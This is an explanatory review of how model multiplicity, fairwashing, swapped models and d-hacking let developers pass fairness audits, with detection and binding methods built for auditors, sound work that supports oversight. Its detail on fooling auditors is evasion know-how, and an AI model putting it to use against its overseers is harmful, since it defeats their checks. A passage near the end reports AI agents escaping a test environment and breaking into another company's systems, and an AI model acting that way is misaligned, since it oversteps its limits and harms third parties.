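# Could AI developers exploit model multiplicity to pass safety audits selectively?

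## What model multiplicity is and what an audit can see

Model multiplicity means that many models can perform equally well on a task but behave differently. In the usual example, a bank uses records of past loans to train two models that predict which new applicants will repay. Both are equally accurate when tested on loans held back from training, but for one applicant, one model predicts repayment and the other predicts default. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how a lender could justify a refusal in such a case, when it could just as easily have used the other model, which is equally accurate and would approve the loan.

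The bank's freedom also matters to an auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model against a standard such as non-discrimination, safety or sound risk estimates. If many models meet the standard as the auditor measures it, a developer can train a large number of them and submit whichever one it prefers. Black and colleagues warned that a developer could look for a model whose inputs seem unobjectionable but whose decisions keep the same disparities as before. How serious this risk is depends on how much equally good models differ and how much of the developer's selection process an auditor can see.

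### How far equally good models differ

Developers score a model by its loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose measured performance lies within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, write it as

R_ε = { f : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) L* }

where L(f) is the loss of model f on held-back data, L* is the loss of the best-performing model and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.01, a model belongs to the set if its loss is at most 1% above the best. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, add the tolerance instead of multiplying by it, and use the error rate on the training data. The difference matters when comparing figures. If the best model errs on 33% of cases, a multiplied tolerance of 1% admits models that err on up to 33.3%, and an added one admits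 models that err on up to 34%.

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between equally accurate models about particular individuals or inputs. Marx and colleagues measure it with two numbers, ambiguity and discrepancy, both calculated relative to a baseline model, the one the developer would normally deploy. For example, ten people apply for a loan, and four models each judge eight of the ten correctly, and no model does better. Model A is the baseline.

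| Model | Applicants it gets wrong | Applicants whose decision changes if it replaces A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 | none |
| B | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| D | 2, 6 | 1, 6 |

If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the best loss is 0.2, and a 1% tolerance allows a loss of up to 0.202. All four models are in the Rashomon set, but a model with three mistakes would not be. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that a single replacement could change. Replacing A with B changes four decisions out of ten, so discrepancy is 40%. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one model in the set would change. Applicants 1 to 6 meet this condition, so ambiguity is 60%.

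The models' error rates limit discrepancy. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined mistakes. Marx and colleagues prove a general bound: discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. Ambiguity can be higher because different rivals change different people's decisions. In their toy example, with 100 data points and four equally accurate models, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

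A company that wants a particular decision about one person, such as a claimant in a lawsuit, needs only one model in the set that gives it, and ambiguity measures how often such a model exists. A company that wants to change many decisions at once needs a single model that changes them all, and discrepancy limits how many one model can change.

Ambiguity and discrepancy can both be large on real data. Marx and colleagues computed them exactly, for simple linear models, on eight American datasets about rearrest or failure to appear in court. With an added tolerance of 1%, between 4% and 53% of people had a competing model that would change their prediction. On a dataset about COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. When they instead fitted 1,100 models to the COMPAS data with a standard statistics package, they found only 10% and 7%. An auditor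 should treat estimates from such a quick search as lower bounds, because a developer that searches harder can find competing models the auditor missed.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list every equally good model in a flexible class such as neural networks, so estimates of the set always rest on a sample. It also shows that scarcity leaves more room for equally good models to make different choices. If ten people compete for five places and six are qualified, two equally good models can choose different groups of five, each with four qualified people. There are 60 such groups. But the models researchers can find may reach only some of the equally useful choices. In a healthcare case study, Jain and colleagues found that many of the less discriminatory choices never turned up.

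Good models for the same task vary in how much they disagree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to study RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It found many models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups, and these agreed about individual prisoners far more than in the theoretical worst case. The models were simple scoring rules with whole-number weights and constraints on how each factor could move the score, which may partly explain the agreement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found substantial disagreement, with two models giving 73.2% of applicants different decile scores. Deciles are a finer scale than yes or no, so this figure is not comparable with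 the 44% for COMPAS. The disagreement was greatest in the middle of the range, where the decision was already least certain.

### Where the differences come from

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five, there are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many of them come within 1% of the best but differ in which variables matter. Breiman also found that dropping a random 2–3% of the data before growing a decision tree could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times, changing only the random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally good. He was concerned with which of the competing explanations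 of the data to believe. Marx and colleagues focused instead on the people whose predictions change depending on which model is used.

Breiman's examples vary the features, the data and the seed, which is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, adds data cleaning, model type, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the developer fixes before training) and the criteria for judging the result. It distinguishes intentional choices, which a developer makes knowing the effect, from conventional ones, which follow habit, and arbitrary ones, such as the seed. A developer cannot know what a seed will do until training is over, so the normal way to choose one is to train several models and compare them. This makes arbitrary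 choices awkward for an auditor, because a developer with something to hide would do the same.

Fixing the seed does not fully determine the model either. Computers round numbers, and adding rounded numbers in a different order can give a different sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of graphics processor order these operations differently, so models trained on them can be equally accurate but give very different predictions. *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023) kept the seed and data order constant, changed only the processor, and noted high fairness violations on an imbalanced set of images. Results also vary when a finished model runs, for reasons that *EigenAI* (2026) lists as processor generations, mathematical libraries and the surrounding software.

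*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes an experiment in which training runs that should have been identical gave fairness measurements that varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases, one model met a US legal threshold on the test data while another violated it. An auditor who saw only the passing model would have had no sign that another had failed.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest demonstration that an ordinary test can miss such differences. The team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's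 standard score did little to predict its score on the pixelated images. The team also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied much more. The correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training task and its test do not determine how the model will behave elsewhere. They also found that ten versions of a skin-condition classifier had different performance gaps between skin types, but they treat this result as exploratory because chance could explain most of the variation.

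More accurate models have a lower ceiling on discrepancy, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical predictions, likewise describes error as the space in which models can disagree. But Black and colleagues argue that in practice better accuracy may bring more multiplicity, because developers often gain accuracy by moving to more complex models, which respond more strongly to small changes in training. Models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but real ones are far enough from it that disagreement can grow without reaching the ceiling. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, still had to deal with multiplicity in large language models that they had adapted to classify tables of data.

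The cost of training limits how many models a developer can produce and choose from. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company such as HireVue, which assesses job applicants from text and video, uses models too complex to train in the numbers needed to map multiplicity. Cost limits the developer less if only the last stage of training needs repeating. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of BERT this way from five full training runs.

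### What an auditor gets to see

An auditor with the least access receives only documents describing the model, its data and its test scores. In a black-box audit, the auditor can also send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but can't look inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because documents alone give no concrete evidence about the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it is not enough. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

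Deeper access covers the model's internals and its history. Casper and colleagues use "white-box" only for access to the internals, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the right to train the model further. They use "outside-the-box" for access to code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Many audits need a broader sense of "white-box", in which the auditor can also see the model's weights, code or training data. Companies need not give everyone all of this access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and governance documents, while technical evaluators examine weights and safety-test logs in a sealed environment from which they cannot export data.

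More access usually brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, but rebuilding it is not enough to detect selection. Chou and colleagues point out that an auditor who reruns the disclosed code on the disclosed data gets exactly the model the developer described. The result doesn't show how many other models the developer trained and dropped. For that, the auditor needs a record of the whole search, showing which models the developer tried, how they scored, and why it kept this one. The record is most useful if the developer pre-registered the search by committing to a plan for training, search and evaluation before seeing results. Black and colleagues made a related proposal that developers write down what makes a model acceptable and how much time and money they had for the search, so that an outsider could judge whether they had looked hard enough. They were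 thinking partly of the legal pressure on US lenders to look for less discriminatory models.

### Selection, and three things that resemble it

A model may pass its audit and then behave badly in use for several reasons, including selection and editing, which Chou and colleagues call soft and hard manipulation. In selection, the developer trains many defensible models and keeps the one with the wanted result. In editing, the developer changes a trained model's parameters directly to get that result. In Chou and colleagues' example of a loan applicant, a developer could search its models for one that gives the applicant the wanted decision, or alter a single finished model until that decision flips and the others stay the same. An auditor with the code and data could detect the editing because the edited model is no longer what the training code produces. The same check would not reveal selection,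 because the training code did produce the selected model.

A developer can also show the auditor a different model from the one its customers get. That deception does not depend on multiplicity, since the two models need not be equally accurate, and the auditor's task is to establish which model is in use. Finally, a single model, neither swapped nor altered since training, may respond differently to inputs that resemble a test than to ordinary ones. This is a separate problem, which an auditor could still face even with a complete record of the developer's search.

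Selection, then, can help a developer through an audit only under two conditions: the audit measures less than it cares about, and the models that pass still differ in what it misses. The 2025 review by Ganesh and colleagues contains a definition that fits this closely. Two models h₁ and h₂ exhibit multiplicity if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every performance measure i, and δ_M(h₁, h₂) > ε_M

where each δ is the difference between the models on some measure and each ε is a threshold. For an audit, the performance measures are whatever the auditor tests, and M is something the auditor cares about and does not test.

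The ten loan applicants show how either condition can fail. Suppose the auditor wants applicant 3 to get a correct decision but tests only overall accuracy. All four models pass, so the bank can use model B, which gets applicant 3 wrong. If the auditor checks applicant 3 directly, model B fails the audit, so having it doesn't help the bank. If the auditor instead cares about applicant 7 and tests only overall accuracy, the test is just as incomplete, but all four models get applicant 7 right, so the bank gains nothing by choosing among them.

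Extra tests may still leave more than one model to choose from. Marx and colleagues found 102 models on the COMPAS data that were within 1% of the best accuracy and also within 1% of the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and other groups.

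## Showing the auditor a different model from the one in use

A company whose model would fail an audit can show the auditor a different model from the one that makes its decisions. In fairness audits, researchers call this fairwashing, because it makes the company's system look fairer than it is. The company may hand over a simple model that supposedly explains the real one, or answer the auditor's queries with one model and its customers' queries with another.

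### Explanations that look fairer than the model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) considers a company whose model is too complex for an outsider to follow, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. People who suspect unfair treatment ask for an explanation. A common way to provide one is to train a simple model, such as a short list of if-then rules, to imitate the complex model's decisions. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer.

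Rationalization, as Aïvodji and colleagues define it, means finding a simple model that imitates the complex one but is fairer. They measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

unfairness = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) |

where ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision and s is the person's group. For example, a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 points. The bank offers an explanation that shows 10 of the approved men as refused and 10 of the refused women as approved. The explanation has 50 approvals in each group, so its gap is zero, yet it agrees with the bank's model in 180 cases out of 200. Its fidelity is 90%.

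The team tried this on US census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The random forest had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. They generated 50 rule lists under each of 12 settings, kept those with at most half the forest's gap, and chose the one that agreed with the forest most often. It had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the forest 90.8% of the time. On the COMPAS records from Florida, the same procedure cut the gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but the chosen list agreed with the original model only 74.8% of the time. Putting more weight on fairness lowered both the gap and the rate of agreement. An auditor might well question an explanation that fails to match the model for one person in four, but the census result would be harder to challenge. FairML, an auditing tool that ranks the inputs a model relies on, placed gender second for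 the census forest and last for the rule list offered as its explanation.

A single complaint is easier to explain away, because the explanation only has to match the model's decision about one person and look fair among similar people. When the team gave fairness the heaviest weight, it found an explanation with no gap for each of the 2,634 women it examined in the census data.

In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the group that had asked for the explanation, which suggested that an auditor might expose a fairwashed explanation by trying it on new people. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on four datasets, with four types of complex model, three types of explanation and four measures of fairness. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, when the explanation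 had to be at least 50% less unfair than the original model.

| Dataset | Demographic parity gap of the original models | Fidelity of the fairer explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census income | 16–17 points | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | 9–10 points | above 96% |
| COMPAS | 24–28 points | above 81% |
| Credit card default | 2–3 points | above 90% |

The credit card figure is less worrying than it looks, because there was little unfairness to hide. But the explanations were about as faithful and as fair for people the company had not seen as for those it had. Many also transferred to other models. An explanation built for a neural network agreed with it on 95% of the census cases, and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. So neither a second group of complainants nor an update to the company's model would reliably expose the manipulation.

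Aïvodji and colleagues trace the problem to multiplicity, because many explanations fit a complex model almost equally well but differ in how fair they look. An auditor can estimate the risk by calculating the range of unfairness among the high-fidelity explanations. This range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS. Choosing a convenient explanation from it resembles X-hacking, in which a developer searches among accurate models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen beforehand. In fairwashing, however, the chosen explanation is a separate model that the company never uses to make decisions.

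### What the disagreements reveal

An auditor who knows which decisions the bank's customers received can measure the 20-point gap directly. It is harder to tell whether the bank built its explanation to hide the gap, because an honest explanation can also look fairer than the model it imitates. To tell the difference, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), look at where the explanation and the model disagree. The next table compares the fairwashed explanation from the loan example with an honest one of equal fidelity.

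| | Bank's model | Honest explanation | Fairwashed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men approved, out of 100 | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Women approved, out of 100 | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Agreement with the bank's model | – | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the bank's approvals that it also approves (men / women) | – | 90% / 90% | 83% / 100% |
| Share of the bank's refusals that it approves (men / women) | – | 10% / 10% | 0% / 17% |

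The honest explanation makes each kind of mistake equally often for men and women. The fairwashed one closes the gap in approvals by predicting refusal for some men whom the bank approved and approval for some women whom it refused.

FRAUD-Detect, the team's method, calculates the rates in the last two rows and the matching refusal rates for each group. It then compares the groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and flags the explanation if the divergence exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the customers' data, the company's decisions about them and the ability to query the explanation, but doesn't need access to the company's model.

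Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on three datasets, and the divergence rose as the fairwashing grew stronger. For decision trees that explained a random forest on the COMPAS data, halving the explanation's unfairness gap made the divergence four times as large. They also simulated a company that knows about the detector and looks for the fairest explanation that keeps the divergence below the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let the company produce an explanation with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107, so it could still hide half of the unfairness. A threshold that works for one model may not suit another, because the divergence also depends on how unfair the original model is.

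If the threshold is too low, the auditor will accuse honest companies. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect explanation of an unfair model will understate the unfairness even if it treats both groups alike. Suppose it approves a share T of the people the model approved and a share F of those the model refused, with the same T and F for each group. Its gap is then smaller than the model's by

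Δ_B × (1 + F − T)

where Δ_B is the model's gap. For the honest explanation in the table, this is 0.2 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 0.04, which is why its gap is 16 points and not 20. FRAUD-Detect cannot tell whether a company welcomed this reduction or merely failed to avoid it, because the disagreements look the same in both groups. The reduction grows as the explanation becomes less faithful, so an auditor should insist on high fidelity as well.

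### Different answers for the auditor and the public

An audit by query has a similar weakness, because the company often knows who is asking. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its Ad Library for scam advertisements, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the scams it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this as a case of a company cleaning up what a regulator would see instead of fixing the whole service. They also mention a study of polarization on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. The Japanese case shows a company tailoring its results to a regulator's queries, though neither case shows a company swapping one predictive model for another to pass a fairness audit.

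A company may need to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that, to bring a gap of d down to a permitted level ε, it must change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of people from the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups and a gap one point over the limit, two changed answers are enough. Suppose the auditor already knows what the model really answers to five of the 400 queries, and each has an 80% chance of escaping the company's notice. By the team's formula, the auditor has about a 2% chance of catching the deception.

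Extra queries do not help if the auditor has nothing to compare the answers with. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained a separate neural network to spot the false answers. It did no better than guessing when it saw only the outputs, however much data or computing power it had. It could detect the manipulation once it had access to the classifiers' internal layers, and the layers closest to the input helped most.

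A company could also answer every audit query truthfully and switch models afterwards. Yan and Zhang proposed manipulation-proof auditing in 2022 to limit what such a switch can achieve. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, describe it as a game. The company first declares what type of model it uses, such as linear models or decision trees. The auditor then queries the company's model h on a set of cases S. After the audit, the company may switch to another model h′ of the same type, provided that it gives the same answers on S, because the auditor could repeat those queries. The models it may switch to are

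H(h, S) = { h′ ∈ H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S }

where H contains all models of the declared type. The audit is manipulation-proof if the gaps of any two models in this set differ by less than a chosen amount. The auditor can choose each query in light of the earlier answers, to narrow the set as quickly as possible.

Careful choice can help if the declared type is simple, because one answer then limits what the model can say about other people. Godinot and colleagues prove that the advantage disappears if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. One answer then reveals nothing about the next person. If the gap is positive when it favours one group and negative when it favours the other, the largest possible difference between two models that match the audit is

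2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 0 queried)

An auditor who queries 10 of the bank's 100 men and 10 of its 100 women is left with 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. The figure is the same whichever men and women the auditor chooses, so no strategy is better than choosing at random. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can memorize any audit set of limited size and still follow a chosen pattern closely elsewhere.

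This is a worst case, because it includes models that approve almost every man and refuse almost every woman, which would be useless to most banks. A company that wants to stay accurate has less freedom, because two models can't disagree more often than their combined error rates allow. To see how much accuracy a company might lose by preparing to evade an audit, the team fitted four types of model to three datasets with many different settings. For each type, it compared the settings that gave the best accuracy with those that left the most room for a switch. The difference in accuracy was below 1% in all but two comparisons, both on the smallest dataset. However, this measures only the accuracy lost by adopting a more flexible model, not how accurate the unfair replacement would be. On the two larger datasets, models tuned purely for accuracy left little room for a switch, so a random audit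 of an honest company would usually be reliable. Godinot and colleagues still conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, because a company that plans to evade the audit can choose the flexible settings.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room remains after an audit of a given size. If the company can use any model at all, it can widen the gap by at least

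(N − B) / s_max

where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, B is the number of cases the auditor can check, and s_max is the size of the larger group. In the loan example, the bank could widen the gap by approving the 40 men it had refused and refusing the 40 women it had approved, so N is 80. If the auditor checks 20 cases, the bank can still widen the gap by 60 points, from 20 to 80, even if all 20 checks fall on decisions it wanted to reverse. Real models are less flexible than this. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, and larger audits reduced the room for manipulation without removing it.

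### Checking against something the company doesn't control

The auditor is in a stronger position if it has some idea of the right answers and the company doesn't know what the auditor knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge the auditor's prior and defines it as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see. The auditor checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether they could have come from a model in this set.

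Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows the auditor's prior can always pass both the fairness test and the plausibility test. At least one plausible model must be fair, because otherwise the auditor could conclude without an audit that the company was unfair. The company can pick such a model and give its answers. A fully public prior, such as a well-known benchmark dataset, therefore gives no protection against this manipulation. They point out that FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness, because the company knows the decisions that the auditor will compare with the explanation.

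Private labelled data can help an auditor detect this. An auditor of a content moderation system might collect posts that the system clearly ought to allow, and expect a competent model's error on them to stay within a limit, τ. A company that alters its answers to look fair may make them less accurate and exceed the limit. The chance of catching it depends on the number of cases and on the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance between the correct answers and the nearest set of perfectly fair answers. If the correct answers are already perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor never catches the company, because it can make its answers fair without making them less accurate. If δ equals τ, detection is certain. These results assume that an honest company always stays within the limit, but in practice an honest company with a poor model could exceed it.

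In simulated audits on employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, the company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the company was limited to manipulations that the auditor's test would miss, and the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap it could hide fell to zero for a model that recognizes whether someone is smiling. For the other three models, the company could still hide some unfairness even in the largest audits. Smiles are easy to recognize, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. When even the best models make many mistakes, the auditor has to allow more errors, and the company can hide its false answers among them.

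If the auditor doesn't know the right answers, it can compare what the company tells auditors with what it shows the public. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. An exact comparison is often impossible because the two sources record different things. A hiring system might give auditors a field for gender, while its public page only accepts a CV. The auditor can guess gender from the first name, but must allow for wrong guesses.

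*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) turns this into a statistical test. The auditor estimates how often its guesses are wrong, works out how many mismatches an honest company would produce by chance, and suspects manipulation only if there are more. The team simulated a company whose model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men, when the audit required at least 80%. The company could pass by changing 32% of women's unfavourable answers on the audit interface. The auditor guessed gender from the endings of French first names and was right 94.2% of the time. It caught the deception 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, and every time when it used about 340, but the larger number left fewer queries for measuring fairness.

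The test works only if the auditor gets the error rate from an independent source, such as a census. A company that supplies the rate itself can exaggerate it enough to account for its own manipulation. The company must also not be able to tell the auditor apart from ordinary users.

The 2026 protocol of Godinot and colleagues instead hides from the company which cases the auditor checks. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases. The company labels all of them and commits to the labels cryptographically, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves only those labels through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. A dishonest company therefore has to make the whole set look fair, with a safety margin in case the auditor's sample looks less fair than the full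 set.

In calculations for three datasets, the extra false answers often roughly doubled the auditor's chance of catching the company by asking questions whose real answers the auditor already knew. On a hate speech dataset, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, the chance remained very small even with 50 such questions. These figures assume the company wants an 80% chance of passing. A company that accepts a greater risk of failure could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch. The auditor still needs the questions with known answers, because the commitment doesn't prove that customers receive the same answers as the auditor.

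All of these methods assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with an auditor. It proposes using several auditors and checking each one's new reports against its earlier ones. The system does not compare auditors with each other, so it does not penalize an honest auditor whose results are unusual.

### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

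The direct remedy is to tie the audit to the model in use. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, and some versions check fairness on the data the system receives in use. Secure hardware can protect the integrity of the audit. Godinot and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computation, while secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. With dated copies of each model, an auditor could compare earlier versions with later ones. When an interpretable model is used to explain decisions, the simplest remedy is to make the decisions with that same model.

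Binding would also matter outside fairness audits. For example, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on a chatbot leaderboard that differed from the one it released. Sometimes the auditor cannot access the relevant model at all. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

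Binding does not prevent selection, because in selection the audited model is the one in use. In the earlier example of ten loan applicants, a bank that preferred model B could show it to the auditor and use it for every customer. Its public and private answers would match, and a proof that the audited and deployed models were identical would succeed. Chou and colleagues suggest that a company could describe its choice as "model search", which is less likely to bring a penalty than falsified outputs.

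## Choosing the model with the best fairness score or explanation

A bank can get a better audit result than it deserves even if it shows the auditor the same model it uses for customers, because it may have picked that model for its fairness score. If the bank trains ten models and reports the one with the smallest gap between men and women, part of the good result is probably luck. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, for selecting, knowingly or not, a model whose good fairness score does not hold on new data.

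### D-hacking

The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers analyse the same data in many ways and publish an analysis that gives a statistically significant result. If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Readers see only the analysis that worked, just as an auditor sees only the model the bank kept. But the bank then uses the model it chose, so the choice may benefit customers even if the score exaggerates the benefit.

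Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area and 1,000 German credit records. They randomly split each dataset into training and test sets ten times. For each split, they trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. The table compares each model type's average gap across the ten splits with its gap on the split where logistic regression had the smallest gap.

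| Model | Boston: average gap | Boston: gap on one split | Germany: average gap | Germany: gap on one split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the Boston data, logistic regression was about twice as unfair on average as the other three models, but on one split it looked like the fairest of the four. A lender that reported only that split could present its least fair model as its fairest. In another test on the same data, with four small neural networks, the network that was least fair on average also had the smallest gap on one of the ten splits.

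The German result is weaker evidence. The averages differ by only about a point, so logistic regression was hardly worse than the others to begin with. Each test part also contained only 200 people. If the two groups were equal in size and about half of each received favourable predictions, a perfectly fair model would show an average gap of nearly 6 points by chance on a test that small.

Black and colleagues recommend that companies treat fairness scores as they already treat accuracy, by measuring them on several splits and reporting a confidence interval. Repeated measurement would have exposed the Boston model, whose average was 20 points. Companies could still benefit from choosing among many models, because the best of ten averages is also partly luck.

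### The arithmetic of picking the best of ten

Suppose a bank trains ten equally accurate models. Their true fairness gaps average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The bank measures each gap on a test set, and the luck of who is in that test set adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. This is roughly the error from testing 1,250 men and 1,250 women when a model approves about half of them. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of

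√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 points

If the gaps and errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations from the mean. The winner therefore looks about 1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 3.4 points better than average. But true differences between the models account for only a fifth of the variance:

1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

Only that fifth of the advantage carries over to new people, so the chosen model's true gap is about 0.7 points smaller than average. The bank would report a gap of 6.6 points for a model whose true gap is 9.3. If the auditor's limit were 8 points, the model would pass when it should fail.

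| Models trained | How much better the winner looks (points) | How much better it is (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Real searches will often exaggerate less than this, because models tested on the same people share part of their error, and the shared part gives no model an advantage.

An auditor can expose the exaggeration by testing the winner on new people whose data played no part in the choice. On average, its gap will return to 9.3 points, because the luck that helped it win does not repeat. But one new test of the same size is not very reliable, because it has its own 2-point error. A test set 16 times as large would cut that error to half a point.

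The test set is also no longer fresh once the bank has seen the result and picked another model. Black and colleagues suggest that a regulator could test models on a hypothetical population that it keeps secret. They note that developers have overfitted even hidden test sets, so the regulator would need to replace its data regularly or use several sets.

The fresh data should also come from the place where the company will use the model. In a second experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested models on applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0 point, but its gap in the rural area was 5.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the support vector machine. On income data, the model with the smallest gap in California, 3.3 points, had a gap of 11.5 points in Tennessee,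 which a fresh sample from California would not have revealed.

### How far a seed moves the score

A developer can get different fairness scores from the same data by retraining the model. *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) found that fairness measures varied substantially between training runs and traced this to randomness in training. Even changing the order of the training data can change the scores.

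In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) checked whether such variation changes an audit's conclusions. They trained a small neural network on each of four tasks: predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. They then retrained each network with a new seed and repeated the audit. Between 3.4% and 8.0% of decisions changed, depending on the task, but only 6 of 60 audit verdicts did.

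Four of the six changes concerned whether a gap between groups was statistically significant, and two concerned whether the groups' rates were close enough to count as equivalent. None of the pass-fail verdicts on whether a gap was within 5 points changed. Nor did any verdict under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

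This gives an auditor only limited reassurance. The largest shift from a new seed was 5.9 points. Since no verdict changed, that gap must have been above the 5-point limit both times, so the network failed both audits. A similar shift in a borderline case could have changed the verdict. Zhang and Chu added this check after seeing their main results, and they tried only one new seed per task, while a developer looking for a pass could try a hundred.

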